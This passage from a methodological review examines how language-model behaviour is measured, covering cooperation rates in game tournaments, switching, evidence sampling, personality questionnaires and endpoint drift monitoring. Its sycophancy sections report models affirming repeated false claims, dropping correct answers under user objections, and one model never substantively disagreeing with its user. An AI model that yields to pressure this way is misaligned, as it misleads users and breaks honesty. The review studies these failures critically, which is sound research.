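The prompt also affects how models play. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. Because the chance of another round (δ) was only 0.25, defecting had the higher expected score even against grim trigger, so Gemini's shift was a reasonable response to a relevant number in the prompt. GPT-4o mini's figure of .167 in that tournament apparently comes from only six decisions, five of which were defections.

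### Twenty-five models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports a much larger comparison of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number.

Affonso's cooperation games included both models from the previous table. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, compared with 88% and 85% in the 2025 tournament with fixed strategies and a 10% chance of ending. GPT-4o mini was again the more cooperative of the two. The games, opponents, wording and temperature all differed, so it's impossible to say which of these differences lowered the rates. But a model's cooperation rate evidently isn't fixed in the way its number of parameters is.

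Affonso also calculated a shorter fingerprint, which depends only on the opponent's last move.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
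| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The headline result is a 48-fold difference between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models faced different opponents. The nine most expensive models, including Opus, played only against fixed strategies, once per combination. The 16 cheaper models also played against one another and against copies of themselves, with five repeats.

The published counts allow a rough correction for differences in opponents' moves. Opponents had just cooperated before 72% of Opus's later moves, but before only 50% of Haiku's. If that rate had been 50% for both models, and each had reacted to cooperation and defection as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 37%. At 72%, the figures would be 68% and 51%. The gap between the two models therefore falls from 32 percentage points to between 12 and 17. This correction is approximate because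 some opponents also react to the model. Opponents' moves can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, since it hardly ever cooperated after either move.

Comparisons between generations are more reliable when the models faced the same kinds of opponents. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 mini and 6% in GPT-5 mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 29% in 2.5 and 57% in 3. Larger models did not follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5.3 (48% versus 23%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (36% versus 56%), though each played few games. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 54%, although Affonso calls the provider the best predictor of cooperation.

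One of the clearest patterns appeared in the last round, where defection can't be punished, so a player who looks ahead has no reason to cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 56%. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not look ahead. A player using tit-for-tat, which ignores the round number, would also show no drop.

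### Giving every strategy the same opponents

Researchers can remove the effect of opponents by asking a model for a complete strategy and testing it on every possible history. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe a strategy in words, either "collective" (favouring the group) or "selfish", and then turn it into a program. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

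The researchers tested the programs in groups of four over seven rounds. A program sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated in each earlier round, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There are 4 possible histories before round two, 16 before round three, and so on, so the number of situations is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

A fingerprint is the program's cooperation rate in each of these. The table gives the averages.

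| Model | Public goods, collective / selfish | Shared risk, collective / selfish | Shared resource, collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a fund that everyone shares. In the shared-risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third game, players harvest a resource that can run out.

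The instruction usually mattered more than the model. In the public goods game, the instruction changed Claude's average by 60 points, while the three models' selfish strategies differed by at most 6 points. However, Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative in all three games.

Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each instruction, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", to check that the results didn't depend on a single word. On average, the strategies for each synonym were closer to those for its own group of synonyms than to those for the opposite group, except for "collective" in the shared-resource game.

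Strategies written by the same model with the same kind of instruction also varied a lot. If the programs contain no random moves, the published distances imply that two of Claude's collective strategies for the public goods game would disagree in at least 28% of situations. So the model doesn't write the same strategy each time, although its strategies have a recognisable average.

The averages also mostly reflect the final round, which contains 4,096 of the 5,461 situations. Gemini's selfish strategies for the public goods game cooperated far more than the others in every earlier round, but its average of 14% barely reflects this. The results may not apply to models that choose each move as they play, since a model might not follow the strategy it would have written.

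### When a steady average hides constant switching

The average can hide what individual players do. Suppose that two groups of four agents choose between A and B for four rounds.

| | Steady group | Switching group |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A A A A | A B A B |
| Agent 2 | A A A A | A B A B |
| Agent 3 | B B B B | B A B A |
| Agent 4 | B B B B | B A B A |
| Share choosing A in each round | 50% | 50% |
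| Switching rate | 0% | 100% |

The switching rate is the share of rounds in which an agent changes its action from the previous round. An agent that ignores the past and picks one of two actions with probability p switches at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A rate above 50% means the agent's choices depend on earlier rounds.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) measured this rate. Pairs of agents running the same small open model played ten rounds of one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 matches, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and have no direct effect on the payoffs.

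| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average across the models. Qwen and Granite account for most of this drop. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story in the prompt, 71 showed significantly less switching with messages and five showed more. In all five, the prompt described the game as a social or team situation.

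Without messages, Qwen's behaviour was unstable from round to round but very predictable, because 92% of its agents switched moves at every opportunity. They did this even in a game where A always earns more than B. In that game, both agents alternated throughout 591 of 600 matches, and in 73% of those they moved in step, from AA to BB and back. Two tit-for-tat players could not alternate in step, because they would repeat the same move forever if they started with matching moves and alternate out of step if they started with different ones.

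Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter would fit the data. Changing how the prompt lists earlier rounds could test this, but they did not try it. If this tendency is the cause, the switching comes from how the model generates text and has little to do with the game.

Alternation also shows why a fingerprint should include the player's own last move. An alternating player always does the opposite of the opponent's previous move if the opponent alternates in step, but against tit-for-tat it always copies that move from the third round on and looks like a perfect reciprocator. Affonso classifies LLaMA 3.3 70B as "anti-reciprocal" because it cooperated more often after a defection, but the two-number fingerprint can't separate a reaction to the opponent from a tendency to switch. A four-number fingerprint that included the player's own last move would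 show the alternation against either opponent.

Switching can come from random choice or from a change in the probabilities themselves. If an agent chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that independent draws from the two rounds differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures the change in policy, and the other two measure randomness. With p = q = 50%, the chance of switching is 50% and comes entirely from randomness. With p = 100% and q = 0%, switching is certain and comes entirely from the change in policy.

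Lorè and colleagues applied this formula by replaying recorded matches with different messages and reading the model's probabilities for A and B, which requires more than black-box access. For Qwen, the partner's current message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Steadier probabilities accounted for 4.2 points of this reduction and less randomness for 8.7. Unrelated text reduced expected switching by 7.4 points, so the meaning of the partner's message can't explain the whole effect. However, the same unrelated text increased expected switching by 8.2 points when the prompt presented it as the partner's message.

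### Choosing what to observe

In these games, a poor result can come from misjudging the opponent or from acting badly on a correct judgement. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion.

The game has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the others give red half the time. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Only this final answer earns or loses points. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, which shows what the player does when the button it prefers is missing.

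Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that each button is the biased one after any set of results. All four buttons start at 25%. One red result multiplies a button's odds against each of the others by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises its probability to 37.5%. A second red from the same button raises it to 52%. If the first result is green instead, the button's probability falls from 25% to about 6%. The best policy is to press the available button with the highest probability each time, then name the most likely one. This policy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games.

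The researchers separate the two skills by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the results of the player's actual button presses. The gap between that rate and the optimal policy's rate is the sampling loss, which comes from poor choices of what to observe. The rest of the player's shortfall is the inference loss.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
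| 46 people | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight models, little or no extended reasoning | 8.0 points | 13.9 points |
| The same models, extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. There was more inference loss to remove, but reasoning also removed a larger share of it, nearly 80% compared with less than 40% of the sampling loss. Excluding games with invalid presses gave a similar result.

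A sampling loss of 5.1 points is substantial, given that GPT-5 without extended reasoning lost only 7.3 points when it chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence. Every model lost more from sampling than people did, and the difference was significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. gpt-oss-20b, the only model with a reported reasoning length, wrote more reasoning text for the presses than for the final answer, so the models were not simply thinking less about which button to press.

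People had one advantage because their screen didn't let them press unavailable buttons. The study also used only one set of probabilities, and other versions of the task could have a different optimal policy. All the models tested are well behind the leading ones at the end of 2026.

### Fitting cognitive variables to the choices

The losses show how much a player's choices hurt its performance, but not what kind of mistakes it makes. Guiomar and colleagues therefore fitted a mathematical model of a player with adjustable variables for memory, decisiveness and habits. Like the optimal policy, the model starts with equal odds on all four buttons, so it doesn't estimate a prior, which was the purpose of the chained estimates.

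Each red result adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to a button's evidence score, and each green subtracts 1.61. A memory variable, β, controls how much each result counts. At β = 0, all count equally. If β is positive, a result from j rounds before the latest has weight e^(−βj), so the player gradually forgets. If β is negative, the earliest results count most. The chance of finally naming button k is

P(k) = ω_k exp(κ h_k) / Σ_j ω_j exp(κ h_j)

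where h_k is the remembered evidence, ω_k is a fixed preference for that button, and κ is decisiveness. Suppose that memory is perfect, there are no fixed preferences, and the evidence makes A three times as likely as B. At κ = 0 the player ignores this, at κ = 1 it chooses A three times as often as B, and at κ = 2 it chooses A nine times as often. The formula for button presses also includes a tendency to repeat the last press and a penalty for unavailable buttons.

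A computer searches for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable, with small penalties for strong habits. For people, κ was 1.7 and β was 0.08. For GPT-5, β was close to zero with and without extended reasoning, while extended reasoning raised κ from 0.7 to 2.1. On this description, GPT-5 already weighted the results evenly, and reasoning made its final answer depend on them more.

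A fit always produces numbers, even if they are meaningless, so the researchers ran several checks. In one, they predicted choices in games left out of the fit, and did better than a baseline for all 38 players (people, the optimal policy and 36 model settings). The baseline was easy to beat because it used only how often the player picked each button. A rule that also used the results, such as pressing the last button that showed red, would have been a harder test.

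The researchers also generated artificial games with known values and checked that the fit could recover them. When they changed one variable at a time, lowering κ increased only inference loss, which suggests that the variables aren't interchangeable. They then simulated new games with the fitted players. Across the 38 players, the simulated and real losses had a correlation of 0.95 for inference but only 0.75 for sampling. One likely reason for the weaker sampling result is that the formula assumes players' reliance on the evidence grows at a steady rate, so it can't describe a sudden change of plan.

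The formula can work well across many players and still describe an individual player poorly. The published values for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort are β = −2.3 and κ = 0.25, which describe a player that remembers little beyond the first result and hardly uses it. The formula predicts that such a player would name the biased button less than 30% of the time, but the model did so in about 46% of games. The published values are averages over several fits, and if those fits disagree, their average may describe none of them. Guiomar and colleagues advise caution about β when a model's choices are nearly random, but 46% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

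## Do patterns last through a conversation and over months?

A habit that appears in one set of games may disappear by the fortieth message of a conversation or after the provider's next update. Testing whether it lasts is hard because the input changes with every turn and the provider may change the model.

### How earlier answers affect later ones

When a user asks the same question twice in one conversation, the model may repeat its first answer because that answer is now in its input, or drop it because the user objects. It may also build on a mistake. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, presents a 12-turn test for unsupported assumptions that accumulate this way, though the pilot has only 27 conversations.

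If the model in the loan example ignored its first verdict, the second would be a fresh draw, and would differ from the first 30% of the time after an approval and 75% after a refusal. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) checked whether real models ignore their first verdict. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Then they asked for the verdict again, without objecting to the first one. The verdicts changed far less often than fresh draws would have.

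Inserted text had a similar effect. When the researchers inserted a rarely given verdict into the model's earlier turn, the model switched back about half as often as independent draws would have, and about 40% as often when the verdict came with a rationale. Ten identical answers in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of a settled judgement than ten from fresh runs, even apart from the smaller effective sample size.

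### Fifty repetitions of a false statement

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested much longer conversations. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. This gave 5,000 replies from each of seven models. Annotators judged whether each reply affirmed or rejected the statement, without knowing which model had written the reply.

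GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 false statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. If the turn number made no difference, a rise this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time, even if none of the first 3 statements were among the later 18. Over all 50 turns, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four replies). The other models stayed below 1.5%. All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

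GPT-3.5 usually rejected a statement throughout the conversation. Sometimes it rejected the statement at first, later agreed, and then went back and forth. In other conversations it alternated from early on, or agreed from start to finish. University of Arizona's *Study* calls the alternation "reverberation", a term that suggests the conversation causes it. But a model with a fixed 50% chance of agreeing at each turn would also go back and forth, so the switching rate has to be compared with chance, as it was for the agents in games. The 5,000 replies imply one conversation per statement, so the researchers couldn't check whether a second conversation would follow the same course.

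The design also leaves the cause of the rise uncertain. The user's insistence may have caused it, or GPT-3.5's behaviour may have deteriorated as the conversation became long and strange. A useful control would be to ask a neutral question 50 times, such as whether fungi are plants. The scoring is a further complication, because a reply that rejected the statement but contained some other significant falsehood counted as an affirmation.

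In a second experiment, 33 prompts escalated from mild disagreement to insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, the highest rate of any model. However, ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's sarcasm made some replies hard to judge, and that the annotators agreed least about this model. The 22.2% is therefore a poor measure of how easily it can be persuaded.

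Rodriguez and colleagues also started new conversations in which they showed the models their own false replies from the first experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs, so those mistakes probably depended on the earlier conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four. Four replies are too few to show that it is bad at correcting itself, and it might have got those statements wrong even without the earlier conversation.

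### Yielding or wavering?

Repeating a question without adding new information gives a baseline for measuring the effect of an objection. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, repeated factual questions this way, mostly on small open models. Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers to 81 trivia questions and repeated them when asked again. Asking further, up to the fifth turn, corrected only two of these answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

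A plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, right answers became less stable, but the models rarely corrected wrong ones. So the models mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, right or wrong. The main prompt told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, so the repetition was not entirely neutral.

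Starting a new chat can help locate the source of a mistake. Most of the Arizona models corrected the errors they had made under pressure when they were asked again in a new chat, but Qwen had made its errors from the first question and repeated them after the restart.

Huang and Zhang's control is stricter. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection and measured the difference in how often the model changed its answer. Some models change their answers without any objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems. If Huang and Zhang had only counted changed answers, they would have attributed all of these changes to the user's objection.

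They tried two main kinds of objection, in which the user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the answer without proposing another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the rate of changed moral verdicts.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
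| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Ten models were ranked by how easily stated opinions swayed them and by how easily challenges did. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so describing a model as generally easy or hard to sway is not very useful. The rankings became more alike when the models had to answer yes or no.

Models gave in to an opposing opinion most on questions where their answers already varied. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's answers varied most, the opposite opinion added 91.7 points. It still added 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of Sonnet 5's initial answers had agreed, so a model can answer consistently across fresh runs and still change its answer under pressure.

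Changing an answer can also be the right thing to do. *FIGS* (2026) criticises some earlier tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, for counting every changed answer as a failure. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, a single rate of changed answers would hide a difference between two models. Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without an objection. Under four of the six polite objections, it did so in 70 to 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and a stated opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones.

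Small details of a test's script can look like traits of the model. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) re-examined the SycEval benchmark, in which models gave way more often when the user's objection came before their answer than after it. At the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points in five tests. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five.

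The researchers then moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19 points more often, while Qwen3-4B gave way 7.8 points less often. Testing both models with only one script would not have shown that the wording affected them in opposite directions.

Reasoning seems to help models resist pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* and found that most resisted better than ordinary models, although misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

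### After the user takes it back

Pressure from a user can still affect a model's answers after the user withdraws it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions from two tests. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer, then asked the model to ignore that argument and answer from factual knowledge. For each question, the study compared the probability of the wrong answer after this request with its probability in a clean conversation.

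For Mistral-7B on the harder test, the probability was still 66 percentage points higher after the request. Having the user admit the mistake, adding a stronger instruction or asking the model to check itself restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and test. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because the model then receives almost the same input as in the clean condition.

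In Shnaidman's controls, neither the length of the conversation nor the mere mention of the wrong answer explained the effect. This suggests that the user's advocacy for that answer mattered, which the Arizona experiment couldn't establish for its own models.

### Two million questionnaire answers

Researchers have also looked for lasting traits with personality questionnaires written for people. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers, mostly from 25 open models. Each model rated the questionnaires' 71 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in 250 different orders.

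Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had an average standard deviation above 0.3 points per statement, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3, and many people would find that unremarkable. Because the reported figure is an average, the answers to a few statements could still vary widely.

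Most of the experiments used temperature zero, and question order mattered only because earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. The variation between orders is therefore mainly drift within a conversation. In a separate comparison using reworded statements, keeping the conversation history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Larger models also gave more extreme ratings, which leave less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the larger models look steadier than they are.

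Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the variation, both in the open models and in two Claude models. The temperature in this test was 0.6 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also made most models more certain of each rating at the moment they wrote it. The same thing happens in the loan example, where most of the uncertainty lies in which reasoning text the model writes, although Tosato and colleagues find the combination paradoxical.

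They also suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. The experiment did not test this, because it varied the prompts and compared existing models without isolating any feature of their design.

#### Is there a trait to measure?

A person's questionnaire score is useful if answers to related items correlate and the score predicts what the person does. Stable answers alone aren't enough, since a model could produce them by rating every statement 4.

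Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly validated their questionnaires for language models, and they cite research both for and against a link between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They also rewrote items that made little sense for a model, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the rewritten items varied about as much as answers to the originals, so odd wording is probably not the main cause of the variation. But this similarity doesn't show that either version measures a trait.

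Huang and Zhang's results give reason to doubt the questionnaires. Someone who scored a model as "agreeable" would probably expect it to give way to both a stated opinion and a mild challenge. But the models that gave way most to one were often not those that gave way most to the other. A better test of the questionnaires would check whether their scores predict this kind of behaviour in new conversations.

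### When the model behind the name changes

Over months, a researcher has to check that the same system is still answering. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a program that does this with black-box access. It regularly sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. This collection is the fingerprint. The program then compares the new replies (Y) with a baseline collected earlier (X), using a measure called energy distance:

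E = 2 × average‖X − Y‖ − average‖X − X′‖ − average‖Y − Y′‖

Here ‖ ‖ means the distance between two replies, and X′ and Y′ are other replies from the same collections as X and Y. The measure is large when replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date. If we code each loan verdict as 1 for approval and 0 for anything else, the measure equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two approval rates. A fall in the approval rate from 70% to 55% gives 0.045.

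Stability Monitor adds the distances for all its prompts and applies a permutation test to the total. Because it repeats this test every few hours, it accumulates evidence with a method that allows for repeated checks. When the evidence is strong enough, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

To test the monitoring program, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time without signalling the change to the program. They switched to another family of models, a newer version, different software for running the model, or a compressed copy with less precise weights. The next hourly fingerprint revealed each change. The program needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These tests show that the program can detect changes, but they provide less evidence about how often it raises false alarms over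 many months.

The program also monitored several companies that host the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, nearly every new fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra counted as a change, while the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed none. In December, the program reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

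If a model approves 70 of 100 loans in March and 55 in September, the provider may have caused the drop by updating the weights, compressing the model, moving it to other hardware or sending some requests to a differently configured server. Someone who sees only the decisions could mistake any of these for a change in reasoning.

Taking a fingerprint of the model on both dates would help, but it wouldn't be conclusive. If the fingerprint test detects a change in the replies, it doesn't identify the cause. If it detects none, the model may still have changed, because replies of a few words may miss a difference that appears only in long reasoning. With an open-weight model, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by keeping the weights, software and hardware fixed.

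### One observer, many conversations

Some people look for lasting patterns by talking to a model for months. *Training Stratigraphy* (Claude and Luo, 2026) reports on more than 47,000 messages over eight months between Zhihan Luo and a Claude model, which is credited as co-author. Luo was in what the paper calls an intimate relationship with the model, and replaced its standard system prompt with a custom one. The paper attributes five patterns in the model's behaviour to training. For example, the model used euphemisms in sexual passages, gradually adopted Luo's way of writing and hedged statements about its own experience.

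A pattern that survives a new system prompt could come from the custom prompt, the conversation or Luo's own wording, and not only from the model's weights, as the paper argues. Both authors could also search an archive of past conversations and observations, so an earlier interpretation could enter a new session and shape what the model wrote there. The paper still treats recurrence in new sessions as evidence of a lasting pattern. The eight months also covered four main versions of Claude, so changes over time may reflect a change of model.

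After Luo pointed out the euphemisms, the model began to write two sentences, the one it had produced and the one it had supposedly suppressed. Luo then judged which fitted the conversation better. This comparison doesn't show that the second sentence existed beforehand, because a model can invent one on request, just as the models in the thought-injection experiment invented reasons for leaving out Einstein.

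The model's agreement adds little support, because the paper reports that in one session of about 40,000 tokens, the model never substantively disagreed with Luo and only elaborated on each idea. The researchers also showed a transcript to a fresh copy of the model, which identified six unusual features. Without a comparison transcript, nobody can tell whether it would have identified six unusual features in any transcript.

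Shorter field notes, such as those people post on LessWrong, can have similar problems. Suppose someone talks once to each of six chatbots, tells them they are being watched for odd behaviour, and notices that one keeps asking whether it is behaving normally. The observer's remark remains in the input, so it may well have caused the questions. If the observer keeps inventing new tests for the chatbots that seem normal, something odd will probably turn up by chance.

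People also tend to save striking replies and forget dull ones, which makes this worse. Such notes can still suggest a pattern worth testing. The observer could start 50 conversations with the remark and 50 without it, save them all, remove the remark from the transcripts, and ask someone else to count how often the chatbot asks about its own behaviour.

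## How far can behaviour identify the reasoning behind it?

Suppose a model refuses almost every loan applicant who missed a payment in the past year, and keeps doing so across fresh runs, new applications and many months. The pattern is reliable, but it doesn't show how the model reaches its decisions. The model might weigh the missed payment against the applicant's income, apply a fixed cut-off, or react to a phrase that tends to appear in applications from people in debt. The evidence fits more than one explanation, which philosophers call underdetermination.

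### Different processes with the same answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an extreme example, an imaginary machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

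Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but only by searching a list. He concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different minds, so he did not require an intelligent being to think as people do.

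*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Whichever side is right about what intelligence is, an hour's transcript could have come from the machine's list or from a person who thought about each reply.

In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson reached a similar conclusion about theories of mental imagery. Psychologists were arguing over whether people store images in a picture-like form or as descriptions. Anderson pointed out that such a theory combines a way of representing information with processes that work on it, and that a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

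In symbols, suppose that a mind encodes an input s as E(s), transforms it with a process T, and turns the result into a response with D. The response is then D(T(E(s))). Now take any reversible translation f into another code, with f⁻¹ as its reverse, and define

E′(s) = f(E(s))

T′(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so for every input

D′(T′(E′(s))) = D(T(E(s)))

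For example, one lender might score applicants for reliability from 0 to 100, add 5 points for a long-standing job, and approve anyone who scores at least 60. Another might score the same applicants for risk, defined as 100 minus reliability, subtract 5 points for a long-standing job, and approve anyone who scores 40 or less. The two lenders store different numbers and apply different rules, but they make the same decision about every applicant.

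### What behaviour can rule out

Both arguments rely on a rival process that gives the same responses to every possible input. Most explanations that people seriously propose are easier to tell apart. For example, Block describes a man called Jones who seems to be a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but he is only passing each opponent's moves to the other. Anyone who suspected this could test it by removing one grandmaster, which would leave Jones with no moves to copy.

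Nobody could expose Block's machine this way, but it is too large to explain how a real language model works. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model could realistically have memorised a much smaller list of answers to well-known test questions. Changing the numbers in the questions would often reveal this.

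Behaviour has ruled out several processes in the experiments on choices and priors. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle, as it did for the academic adviser, but no such mixture fitted the choice rates in any of the 24 sets of moral choices that contained a majority cycle. GPT-4o mini's coin chains can't have revealed a prior, because their end points depended on their starting points.

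Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers still need behavioural evidence when they can look inside a model. They discuss attempts to find beliefs in language models with probes. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the statement the model is reading is true. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the researchers infer that the model represents truth. But the probe may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as wide acceptance among experts. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing a negation.

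Friedman and Duede worry mainly that a probe may not distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A bank might accept that a payslip is genuine when it makes a small loan, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A researcher could test for the difference by telling a model in some runs that the bank is insured against losses and in others that it isn't. The insurance has no bearing on whether the payslip is genuine, so a model that treats the payslip as genuine only when the bank is insured is behaving as if it accepts the claim without believing it.

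They also use an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers had studied their nervous systems by applying signals to the whole fish. Observations of hunting fish showed that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

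The example supports testing a system in many realistic situations, but it doesn't show that outputs are more informative than internals. Researchers could vary the bank's insurance and record the model's activations as well as its answers. Friedman and Duede also claim that internal methods don't even provide the largest part of the explanation, but their examples don't establish this.

### From prediction to mechanism

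The statement that a model follows a rule can mean several things, and some need much more evidence than others.

A formula can predict a model's behaviour without describing its reasoning. Suppose someone fits a formula to a thousand of a model's loan verdicts, and it predicts 95% of new ones from the applicant's postcode. The model might never use the postcode. It could be reacting to income, which differs between areas. The formula would still work until the bank received unusual applications, such as those from rich people in poor areas.

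A stronger claim is that the model acts as if it followed a particular rule, such as refusing anyone who missed a payment in the past 12 months. The verdict should then change when a researcher moves the missed payment from 13 months ago to 11 and changes nothing else. The researcher also needs cases that separate this rule from other possible rules. If most people with a recent missed payment have low credit scores, the test should include some with high scores. Such an experiment shows that something in the prompt causes the verdict, which the postcode formula can't show.

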